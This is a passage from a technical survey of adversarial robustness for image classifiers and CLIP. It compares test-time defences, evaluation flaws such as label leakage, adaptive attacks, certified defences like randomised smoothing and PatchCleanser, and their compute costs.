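*R-TPT* (2025) drops the second part, the disagreement between views, to avoid conflicts in the optimisation. Suppose that, with two classes, one view gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another, still affected by the attack, gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693, of which 0.325 comes from the views' own uncertainty and 0.368 from their disagreement. Minimising the disagreement would pull the good view towards the bad one. R-TPT instead makes each view more confident separately, then combines their predictions, giving more weight to views whose features are closer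 to those of other views, as a measure of reliability.

*ATAC*, which proposes a rival method, points out that the misclassified views can also form a tight cluster, which R-TPT would then treat as reliable. In its tests, R-TPT was still much more robust than TTC. With ViT-B/32, 10-step PGD and a budget of 4/255, R-TPT averaged 33.05% robust accuracy over 13 datasets, compared with 19.74% for TTC. R-TPT's clean accuracy was about 60%, two points below that of undefended CLIP. Its robust accuracy ranged from 76.33% on STL10, a set of images of everyday objects, to 0.42% on Country211, where the task is to name the country in which a photograph was taken.

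*TAPT* (2024) tunes prompts for both the image and text encoders. It starts from prompts already tuned on ImageNet, so unlike TTC it needs some preparation. The paper reports that TAPT improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 36.6% with ViT-B/16 and 38.0% with ViT-B/32 on 11 datasets.

### Correcting the embedding

ATAC changes neither the image nor the prompts. It estimates how the attack has moved the image's embedding and moves it back. The method makes five altered copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. Such changes disrupt adversarial perturbations but hardly affect how CLIP sees a clean picture. For each copy xᵢ, ATAC computes the drift

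dᵢ = f(xᵢ) − f(x).

If the copies have partly escaped the attack, their drifts should all point back towards the original embedding. On a clean image they should point in different directions. ATAC therefore takes the average drift, d̄, and measures how well the five agree with it, by averaging cos(dᵢ, d̄). If the result exceeds 0.85, the corrected embedding is

f(x) + 7 × d̄,

and otherwise the embedding stays as it was. (The paper prints the subtraction in dᵢ the other way round. That would move the embedding away from the altered copies, against the method's own reasoning, so it is probably a slip.)

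A threshold of 0.85 is less strict than it looks, because each drift is part of the average it is compared with. Five drifts of equal length would score 1/√5, or about 0.45, if they were at right angles to each other, and 0.85 if their average pairwise cosine similarity were about 0.65.

The table gives some of ATAC's results under the same attack as before, PGD at 4/255 on ViT-B/32.

| Dataset | Undefended CLIP, clean | ATAC, clean | ATAC, attacked |
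|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.12% | 79.39% | 91.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.14% | 52.65% | 86.27% |
| Flowers102 | 65.46% | 64.29% | 85.69% |
| Country211 | 15.25% | 16.45% | 65.55% |
| Average of 13 datasets | 62.57% | 60.20% | 80.94% |

ATAC classifies attacked images more accurately than clean ones on all 13 datasets, and on Country211 its accuracy is four times as high on attacked images. Its true robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy, which averages 60.20%. Its accuracy on attacked images averages 80.94%, so at least a fifth of the images were classified correctly only because of the attack.

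PGD reveals the correct label to the defence, because it uses that label to compute its gradient and moves the image away from it. If CLIP wrongly classifies a photograph from Portugal as Spain, a real attacker would leave the image alone. The test program runs PGD anyway and pushes the embedding away from "Portugal". ATAC detects a consistent drift, moves the embedding a long way in the opposite direction, and arrives at "Portugal". The test counts this as a successful defence, though the same system would have answered "Spain" without an attack.

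*ATAC* acknowledges that its method exploits a flaw in untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label. It reports that the method still does better than other defences against attacks that limit or remove the flaw.

### Scoring images the model already got wrong

*ReACT-CLIP* calls this problem label leakage and says that it inflates the reported robustness of defences that correct embeddings. It names AOM and Defend-CLIP as two such defences whose original evaluations do not account for this leakage. AOM averages the embeddings of several noisy copies of an image and moves the image's embedding towards that average, or slightly past it. Defend-CLIP makes the same correction, but only when a measurement suggests that the image is adversarial.

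ReACT-CLIP's tests attack only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly, and pass the others to the defence unchanged. This prevents a defence from scoring higher by using labels that an unnecessary attack has revealed.

This scoring does not make the test a strong one. With it, AOM correctly classified 55.10% of clean CIFAR-10 images but 74.26% of the same images when they were attacked at 4/255. AOM corrects every image, whether or not it was attacked, and the correction seems to suit attacked images much better than clean ones.

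### Matching the correction to the attack

Most later methods try to remedy the fixed settings of earlier ones. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* argues that TTC fails under strong attacks because it derives its counterattack from the corrupted image and because its all-or-nothing threshold does not account for how badly the image has been corrupted. The paper's method, MAC, guides the counterattack with several altered views of the image and adapts it to the corruption. According to the paper's supplement, robustness depends on the choice of alterations, which may not suit medical or satellite images.

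ReACT-CLIP instead adapts the correction that AOM makes. It adds weak noise and then stronger noise to the image, measures how far the embedding moves each time (d_low and d_high), and computes the relative increase

r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low.

Attacked images tend to have a larger r than clean ones, and r tends to grow with the size of the perturbation. The method uses it to set the strength of the noise in the copies that make up the average:

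σ = 0.03 + 0.042 × r.

If the embedding moves by 0.2 under weak noise and 0.3 under strong noise, r is 0.5 and σ is 0.051. If it moves by 0.1 and 0.4, r is 3 and σ is 0.156. ReACT-CLIP then averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies and moves the original embedding toward that average, going twice the distance between them.

ReACT-CLIP uses a second measurement, J, to decide whether to correct the embedding. J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between CLIP's predictions for the image and for a slightly altered copy, which is zero if the predictions are the same. The method corrects the embedding only if r + J is at least 0.7. Among clean images that CLIP classifies correctly, adding J raised the share left uncorrected from 74.22% to 95.44%.

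The next table gives *ReACT-CLIP*'s results on ViT-B/32, averaged over 12 datasets, under 10-step PGD attacks with L∞ budgets. SS-TPT is a recent form of prompt tuning.

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.52% | 3.40% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| PMG-AFT | 45.66% | 30.67% | 5.63% | 0.47% | 0.13% |
| TTC | 62.57% | 32.35% | 23.31% | 9.74% | 5.52% |
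| MAC | 66.14% | 23.72% | 33.29% | 18.98% | 8.75% |
| SS-TPT | 63.27% | 55.19% | 36.66% | 24.22% | 13.10% |
| AOM | 50.60% | 55.86% | 49.62% | 30.83% | 13.33% |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.70% | 47.42% | 46.85% | 28.14% | 10.64% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38% | 58.47% | 61.04% | 59.92% | 59.83% |

The other defences lose most of their robustness as the budget grows, while ReACT-CLIP stays near 60%. Choosing σ for each image accounts for nearly all of this difference. With a fixed σ of 0.1 and a threshold on r alone, the method is the same as Defend-CLIP and keeps 10.64% at 16/255, compared with 60.50% when σ varies.

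*ReACT-CLIP* presents this steady accuracy as the method's main strength, but Athalye and colleagues listed it as a symptom of a failed attack. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so it should never help the defender. Yet ReACT-CLIP does better at 16/255 than at 1/255, and MAC does nearly ten points better at 4/255 than at 1/255. The paper's explanation is that small perturbations are harder to tell from clean images, so the method leaves some of them uncorrected. An attacker allowed 16/255 could therefore do more damage by using only 1/255. ReACT-CLIP's robust accuracy at the largest budget is at most 58.47%, and probably lower, because a better attack could choose the most damaging size for each image.

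ReACT-CLIP's accuracy also depends on the type of attack. On nine of the datasets at 4/255, it was 63.67% under 100 steps of PGD and 59.69% under ten steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The formula for σ was set using PGD images from Caltech256, one of the 12 test datasets, at 1, 4, 8 and 16/255, the same budgets as in the main test. However, the method remained stable at 24/255 and 32/255, which were not used to set the formula.

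### How much the set-up matters

*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) also aims to separate attacked images from clean ones, but it tests incoming images with a backdoor, which is a hidden response that a model gives when its input contains a chosen trigger. The table compares its clean and robust accuracy with that of four other defences. LPF is presumably a low-pass filter, which blurs the image slightly, and ET3 is another recent test-time method.

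| Dataset | None | LPF | R-TPT | TTC | ET3 | Backdoor as Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 68.1% | 64.2% | 71.2% | 54.7% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| ImageNet, attacked | 0.6% | 43.2% | 60.0% | 35.8% | 16.1% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 93.4% | 94.3% | 90.2% | 94.1% | 86.7% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 1.1% | 71.0% | 82.1% | 18.4% | 45.9% | 53.7% |
| Caltech101, clean | 85.3% | 86.3% | 89.0% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 84.2% |
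| Caltech101, attacked | 5.0% | 77.5% | 81.6% | 41.6% | 50.5% | 65.7% |

Backdoor as Probe narrowly leads on attacked ImageNet images, but R-TPT and LPF are both far ahead of it on the other two datasets. If LPF is just a blur, then a blur protects CLIP better than TTC does on all three datasets. That result reflects the attack more than the filter, because an attacker who expected a blur would design perturbations to survive it.

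*Backdoor as Probe* reports that the anti-adversary layer raised CLIP's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 1.1% to 78.5%, even though the layer cannot change a label and so should have had no effect. Xing and colleagues tested their own adaptation of the layer on the same dataset and measured 12.39% at 1/255 and 0.32% at 4/255. The most likely explanation for the 78.5% figure is that the layer's steps were too large or contained some randomness, which accidentally undid the attack.

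R-TPT's results are also inconsistent. *ATAC* reports 33.84% accuracy for it on attacked CIFAR-10 images, while *Backdoor as Probe* reports 82.1%. The undefended models had different clean accuracies, 85.12% and 93.4%, so the two tests must have used different versions of CLIP or prepared the images differently. The 48-point gap between the R-TPT results is larger than most of the differences between defences within either test, so it is unsafe to compare figures across papers.

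### Attackers who know about the defence

Nearly all the figures above come from oblivious attacks. Xing and colleagues give the attacker CLIP's weights and gradients, but no knowledge of what the user does at test time. *ReACT-CLIP* says that its attack "does not observe the defensive intervention", and that TTC, MAC, AOM and Defend-CLIP were all tested in the same setting. Like *Beyond False Stability*, it argues that real attackers will not know about the defence.

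Xing and colleagues do describe an attack on TTC. The attacker replaces the whole counterattack with a single step from random noise n, and maximises

L(f(x + n + η∇‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖), y),

where η is the size of the step. This formula already contains a gradient, so following its slope takes second derivatives, as it did with the guided purifiers that Kassis and colleagues examined. Xing and colleagues say that the attack may break TTC, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports a test of it.

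*ATAC* reports adaptive tests and describes the result as "nontrivial robustness" that surpasses other test-time defences, which is a much weaker claim than 80.94%. ATAC should be fairly easy to attack directly, because its five flips and rotations are fixed in advance and an attacker can compute exact gradients through them. Only the threshold has no useful gradient. But a defence for CLIP doesn't need to be very robust to compete with fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning method PMG-AFT kept only 10.70% accuracy in Xing and colleagues' tests at 4/255 against an attacker who knew everything about the model.

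*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) re-tested six recent test-time defences for CLIP and found that they fail under basic adaptive attacks, so their reported robustness was substantially overestimated. It traces the failures to a shared assumption that a chosen measurement will differ between clean and attacked images. Each defence uses such a measurement to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's prediction. The paper introduces an attack, CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference), that produces adversarial images violating this assumption without computing full gradients through the defence. An attacker can also combine it with existing attacks to make them stronger. In tests on 13 datasets, CLIP-MAD markedly reduced the robustness of a range of defences.

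TTC, ATAC and ReACT-CLIP all depend on a measurement of this kind, so an attacker who controls it can make them ineffective. If an adversarial image has a τ above 0.2, TTC adds only random noise, which by itself left CLIP with 0.06% accuracy at 4/255. If the drifts of the five copies disagree enough, ATAC leaves the embedding unchanged and is no more robust than plain CLIP. The same is true of ReACT-CLIP when r + J is below 0.7. With natural logarithms, J cannot exceed 0.69, so an attacker who keeps r close to zero does not need to control J.

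The attacker still has to fool both CLIP and the measurement with the same perturbation. A similar requirement weakened the attack on DRAM, but fooling CLIP leaves more of the perturbation budget unused. Perturbations of 1/255 already reduce the undefended model to about 3% accuracy, so an attacker allowed 4/255 can use much of the rest to make the image look clean.

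## Repairs that come with a guarantee

According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 16.8% in a test that controlled the repair's randomness. A better attack could lower that figure further, but no attack can invalidate a certificate. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the system's prediction for an image, even if the attacker knows the whole defence. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and can certify at that radius, is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

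### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can provide certificates for any classifier. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and outputs the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an L2 length below

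R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winning label. Here p is a lower bound on the winner's share of all possible noisy copies, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. At p = 0.5 the radius is zero.

Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the model labels 9,930 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat". The observed share is 0.993, and with 99.9% confidence the true share is at least 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, R is about 1.16.

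The proof works because the noisy copies of the original image and those of the attacked image form two overlapping clouds. A classifier that labels 99% of the first cloud "cat" must also give that label to much of the second. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would do worst on the second cloud. It has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation δ, and the share of "cat" labels in the second cloud is then

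Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower the share from 99% to 91% at worst, and only one of length 1.16 can lower it to 50%. The proof assumes nothing about the network. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

On a 224 by 224 image, an L∞ budget of 4/255 allows a perturbation with an L2 length of about 6.1, much larger than the certified radius of 1.16. That radius covers an L∞ budget of only 1.16/√150,528, or about three-quarters of 1/255. Stronger noise could increase the radius, but it also hides more of the picture. Adding copies increases the radius very slowly, because even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about p. With σ = 1, certifying a radius of 6.1 would take more than ten billion copies, all with the same label.

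Other kinds of noise do not solve this problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved for a wide class of noise distributions that the largest certifiable L∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise, which offsets some of this loss.

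The attacker can still stop the system from answering. Cohen and colleagues' method abstains if the vote is too close, so it has at most a 0.1% chance of outputting a label other than the true winner. On unattacked ImageNet images with σ = 0.25, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. In the cat example, a perturbation of length 1.1 is within the certified radius but could lower the share of "cat" labels to 55%. The system would then often abstain with 100 copies, which are too few to distinguish 55% reliably from a tie, but 10,000 would be enough.

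Ordinary networks classify noisy images badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Smoothing in its original form therefore still requires special training.

### Cleaning each copy before it votes

Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the classifier by removing the noise from each noisy copy before classifying it. The proof still holds because the denoiser and classifier together form a single function. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced the method with custom-trained denoisers. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 33% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues.

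Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier and trained neither. For each copy, their system works as follows:

1. Add normal noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the diffusion time at which (1 − α)/α = σ², so that the model expects this amount of noise, and multiply the noisy copy by √α.
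3. Run the diffusion network once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate and count its label as one vote.

In step 2, σ is on the diffusion model's scale from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1, and α is 0.5.

DiffPure denoises in many steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that a single step made the images easier to classify. The usual multi-step process adds fresh noise at each step and tends to add sharp details that weren't in the original, while a single step gives a blurrier but more faithful image. A multi-step process without fresh noise did better still. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, it raised a transformer's accuracy on denoised images from 50.8% to 54.0%, but it ran the diffusion network 35 times per copy.

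A later method, from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), makes the classifier more robust to the denoiser's mistakes. It searches for noise that makes the denoised image hardest to classify, then fine-tunes the classifier on those images. This is a form of adversarial training, so the defence now requires some training.

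The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at different L2 radii. Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each, and Hedayatnia and colleagues tested 100 images with the same number of copies per image. The second row gives the best result at each radius from the earlier methods that Carlini and colleagues list.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
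| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Best earlier method | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Carlini and colleagues claim the best results at radii up to 2, but in their own results an earlier method is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2. Their 14-point lead at 0.5 probably comes partly from their classifier, which had extra training data and reaches 88.6% accuracy on clean images. With a network trained only on CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy on that dataset at 0.5 was 55.7%, below the 60.4% of the best earlier method without extra data. Fine-tuning the network on denoised images raised their certified accuracy to 63.8%.

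No single system achieves all the figures in a row, because each entry uses whichever noise level works best at that radius. With σ = 0.25, Carlini and colleagues' system certifies 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5 but none at 1.0. With σ = 1, it certifies some images at 3.0, but only 50.0% at 0.5, and its clean accuracy falls to 60.0%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to avoid this trade-off by varying the noise level from image to image.

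Hedayatnia and colleagues tested on only 100 images, so their figures have a margin of error of about nine points either way. In their comparison, Carlini and colleagues' method had 62% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 without fine-tuning and 68% with ordinary fine-tuning, so the adversarial search added six points. At a radius of 2.0, it added one point, or one image.

Two papers try to avoid classifying so many copies. *RRISE* (2026) trains a network to predict the result of the vote and calibrates its predictions to give radii that hold with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification. It also reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3 (L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes), compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. However, it calculates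 the effect of the noise from a locally linear approximation of the network, so its guarantee may be only as good as that approximation.

### Why DiffPure can still fail

DiffPure with a majority vote is very similar to Carlini and colleagues' system. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers it too, because the theorem allows the denoiser and classifier to be random. Yet Kassis and colleagues found it was only 39.45% accurate under attack.

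Both results can be true because the attack goes beyond the certified radius. At DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting, the noise has a σ of about 0.17 for pixel values from 0 to 1, so even a unanimous vote over 100,000 noisy copies of an image would certify an L2 radius of only about 0.6. The attacker's L∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.74.

Within the certified radius, a repair followed by a vote keeps the same winning label whatever the attacker knows, so test-time defences do not always fail against informed attackers. Adversarial training alone does not provide this guarantee.

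However, the protected region is small. Kassis and colleagues object that perturbations can exceed the certified radius and still be invisible to people. They also consider thousands of copies per image impractical. An operator could use fewer copies for everyday predictions, but the system would then abstain more often.

### Masking out a patch

In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels in one small region as much as they like but can't change the rest of the image. They could do this by sticking a printed patch on an object. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a defence that hides parts of the image until the patch can no longer affect the answer. It works with any image classifier.

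The defender first chooses a maximum patch size, then makes a set of masks such that at least one completely covers a patch of that size wherever it is. For a 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 image (about 2% of the pixels), 36 overlapping masks of 64 by 64 are enough. When an image arrives, the system:

1. classifies it 36 times, with a different mask each time, and outputs the label if all 36 predictions agree;
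2. otherwise takes each mask whose label differs from the most common one, adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and outputs the differing label if all these predictions agree with it;
3. outputs the most common label from step 1 if no label passes step 2.

The defender needs a second round of masking to tell which label to trust. If one mask in the first round covers the patch, the model predicts the correct label for that masked image, but the attacker may have made the other 35 predictions agree on a wrong one.

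Xiang and colleagues prove that the system always gives the correct label if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. There are three ways the system could give a wrong label, and this condition rules out all of them:

- The predictions in step 1 cannot all agree on a wrong label, because one mask covers the patch and gives the correct label.
- A wrong label cannot pass step 2, because one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the correct label.
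- The system cannot reach step 3 with a wrong label in the majority. The mask that covers the patch would have given the correct label in step 1, and adding any second mask would still give the correct label, so the system would already have output it in step 2.

The defender checks all 666 combinations of one or two masks to certify a labelled test image. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, PatchCleanser has 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The undefended transformer has 84.8% clean accuracy, and the best earlier certified defence had 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy. PatchCleanser never abstains. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, reached 74.3% certified accuracy, but it only has to detect the patch, and an attacker can make it reject every image.

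The guarantee holds only if the real patch is no larger than the defender assumed. The defender can assume a larger patch to be safe, but the masks then hide more of the image. Certified accuracy is 46.1% for a 64 by 64 pixel patch and 20.5% for a 112 by 112 pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the image. Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. In a test on 500 images, it was 68.2% for one square covering 1% of the image, 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle of that area, and 45.8% for two 1% squares.

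PatchCleanser is still a standard point of comparison. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) calls it the best certified patch defence for single-label images and extends it to multi-label images, while *CertMask* (2025) compares a newer masking method mainly with PatchCleanser. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) instead improves the classifier by training it on masked images. It leaves PatchCleanser's algorithm unchanged, so the proof still applies.

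The certification check needs the correct label and the clean image, and an operator has neither when an image arrives. Xiang and colleagues therefore present certified accuracy as an estimate of how the system will perform in use, not as a guarantee for each new image. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking defence that can certify the recovered label of an image that already contains a patch. Randomised smoothing can calculate a radius for any image that arrives. If the radius is at least as large as the attacker's L2 budget, the clean original would have received the same label, though that label may still be wrong.

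Smoothing and PatchCleanser certify against different attacks, so neither certificate replaces the other. Turning a black 32 by 32 patch white changes the image by an L2 distance of about 55, far beyond any radius in the smoothing results. PatchCleanser's masks cannot remove a faint perturbation spread over the whole image.

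## What each approach costs

Certifying one image with 10,000 noisy copies means running the classifier 10,000 times, and PatchCleanser runs it at least 36 times per image. An adversarially trained network runs only once per image but takes much more computation to train than an ordinary one. A fair comparison has to include the computation for training and for classifying images, the accuracy each defence loses on clean images, and the work of testing it properly.

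### Training

A convenient unit is the forward pass, one run of the network on one image. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation. An ordinary training step therefore costs 1 + 2 = 3 forward passes per image. Each PGD step also needs a forward and a backward pass, so K attack steps add 3K, and the total is

3K + 3 = 3 × (K + 1).

Adversarial training with K attack steps takes about K + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training. That is about eight times as much with the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used, and about eleven times with the ten steps that are now common.

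This slightly overstates the compute needed, according to a detailed count by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. In training, the backward pass calculates how the loss depends on each layer's activations and on the weights. An attack doesn't need the calculation for the weights, so its backward pass takes only about as much compute as one forward pass, and ten attack steps take the equivalent of 20 forward passes. Their training method, TRADES, also penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked version. It needs one more pass to get the clean prediction for the attack, and six to update the weights using both versions. The total is 27 passes, nine times the three needed for ordinary training.

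Adversarial training can take a lot of computing time even on small images. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report that training one large network on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs (passes through the training set) took more than 16 days on four V100 graphics cards, or over 1,500 hours of computing on one card. Most runs were much shorter, since the whole study trained 320 models in a little over ten thousand hours.

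The most obvious way to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training is to use fewer attack steps. Single-step training takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training, but it can produce a network that resists only single-step attacks. Two or three steps take three or four times as much compute as ordinary training. Debenedetti and colleagues' results suggest that this may be a good trade-off. In their statistical model for predicting robust accuracy from the training settings, the most useful predictors were synthetic data, the loss function and the size of the network, rather than the number of attack steps.

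"Free" adversarial training saves more computation by using the gradients from each backward pass to update the network's weights and the pixel perturbation at the same time. It repeats this several times on each batch and reduces the number of epochs by the same factor, so the total computation is close to that of ordinary training. The drawback is that each perturbation comes from a slightly outdated version of the network.

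Fine-tuning an existing model can take even less compute because it needs fewer images. For example, adversarially fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on 100,000 images for ten epochs, with two attack steps, would take the equivalent of nine million forward passes, counting each backward pass as two forward passes. Ordinary training on CLIP's original 400 million images, once each, would take the equivalent of 1.2 billion.

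### How far more computation goes

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the most efficient way to spend a training budget. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and fitted the resulting loss with a formula of the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they get. In the full formula, B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, because poor images limit what a network can learn from them.

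The fit implied that an earlier leading model, with 267 million weights and 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Using the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million weights on more images and reached 71.59% robust and 93.11% clean accuracy. The new model needs less than a third as much computation to run, but they estimate that matching the earlier model's robustness saves only about 20% of the training computation.

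Operators who expect heavy use can take this trade further by training a smaller network with more computation, since the extra training happens only once and every image then takes less computation to process. According to the same formula, a network half the size of the best one for a given budget needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss.

With more compute, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Training used 500 million images, counting repeats, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The RobustBench record for CIFAR-10 at this perturbation limit of 8/255 has risen only slightly since, to 75.28% in Bunzel's 2026 comparison.

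The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfect synthetic data. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times more than the team's best model used. Part of the remaining gap may come from the test itself. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong, and the researchers judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original class. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49%. This small study suggests that a perfect score at 8/255 is not a sensible target.

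Debenedetti and colleagues are more pessimistic about computation. They took the best robust accuracy at each level of training computation and fitted

accuracy = C × (computation)^0.01.

With an exponent of 0.01, a hundredfold increase in computation multiplies robust accuracy by 100^0.01, or about 1.05, which would raise 57% to just under 60%. The paper concludes that extra computation improves robustness much less than ordinary accuracy, although it takes the figures for ordinary training from other research.

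Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million synthetic images, so they could not show the gains that Bartoldson and colleagues later got from hundreds of millions. They found that robustness improved faster with computation when synthetic data was available. Both studies therefore support using extra computation for more data as well as larger networks. Debenedetti and colleagues also got only 59.92% robust accuracy from a published recipe that reported 63.58%, so an operator who follows such a recipe may do all the training and still get a weaker model than expected.

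### Running the defence on every image

A test-time defence can avoid the extra computation of adversarial training, but it adds computation for every image. Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences and compared the running time of each with that of the same model without the defence. The ratio between the two times depends on the hardware, the network and the quality of the code.

| Defence | Time relative to the static model | Static model |
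|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 2× | Adversarially trained |
| ATLD+ | 4× | Little robustness |
| Anti-adversary layer | 8× | Adversarially trained |
| AID-purifier | 40× | Adversarially trained |
| HD | 46× | Adversarially trained |
| Closed-loop control | 59× | Little robustness |
| Adaptive Denoising Purification | 176× | Little robustness |
| Contrastive repair | 407× | Adversarially trained |
| Label-consistency repair | 518× | Little robustness |

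Five of the nine test-time defences ran on adversarially trained models. An operator who used them this way would need the computation for adversarial training plus extra computation for every image.

Diffusion purifiers are slow because they run a large network many times. *NADD* reports times for one ImageNet image on an H100, a high-end graphics card. DiffPure takes 4.13 seconds for its 100 steps, Lee and Kim's purifier takes 46.98 seconds for eight repairs in a row, and NADD takes 1.08 seconds for 29 steps. By these times, NADD is about 3.8 times as fast as DiffPure and about 43 times as fast as Lee and Kim's purifier, although *NADD* claims a 47-fold improvement over the latter.

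More graphics cards let a service process more images at once, but they don't shorten the wait for any one image, because the denoising steps have to run one after another. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame, and a single step of DiffPure takes about 41 milliseconds at the measured speed.

A one-step purifier would remove most of the delay, taking about 0.04 seconds per image at the speeds above. *NADD* suggests future work on consistency models, which are designed to generate an image in a single step. Carlini and colleagues' certified defence already denoises in one step, but it needs many noisy copies of each image. Processing 10,000 copies one after another at 0.04 seconds each would take nearly seven minutes.

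Defences for CLIP vary just as widely in the resources they need. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* measured their running time and additional graphics memory per image on an A100 card. MTA, which needs no tuning, combines the embeddings of up to 127 altered views of the image.

| Method | Seconds per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 0.06 | 0.18 GB |
| TTC | 0.08 | 0.25 GB |
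| MAC | 0.14 | 0.27 GB |
| TAPT | 3.57 | 8.87 GB |
| MTA | 6.68 | 0.23 GB |
| R-TPT | 6.73 | 1.89 GB |

TTC and MAC can process images in batches, while the other three defences handle them one at a time. TAPT's figures come from a more demanding version of CLIP, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

The table probably understates MAC's overhead. MAC makes two views of an image and takes four gradient steps on each. With the passes that measure corruption and produce the final prediction, it needs at least 22 forward passes, compared with one for undefended CLIP. Yet MAC took only 2.3 times as long, so most of undefended CLIP's 0.06 seconds must be spent on other work, such as loading the image. On a busy server that does this work in parallel, MAC could take much closer to 22 times as long as undefended CLIP.

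A defence that needs few resources is still of little use if an attack can get around it. MAC's average robust accuracy across ten datasets fell from 45.2% under an oblivious attack to 17.5% under an adaptive one.

### Accuracy on clean images

Test-time defences usually have higher clean accuracy than adversarial training. The table shows the range for several methods of each type. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures come from *NADD*, where the test-time defences are DiffPure, Lee and Kim's purifier and NADD itself. The CLIP figures come from the supplement to "When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder" and compare three kinds of adversarial fine-tuning with TTC and MAC.

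| Task | Adversarial training | Test-time defences |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5–88.6% | 90.1–90.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 88.8–92.2% | 90.4–90.7% |
| ImageNet | 53.8–67.4% | 70.7–76.2% |
| CLIP, average of five datasets | 47.8–59.1% | 64.4–66.6% |

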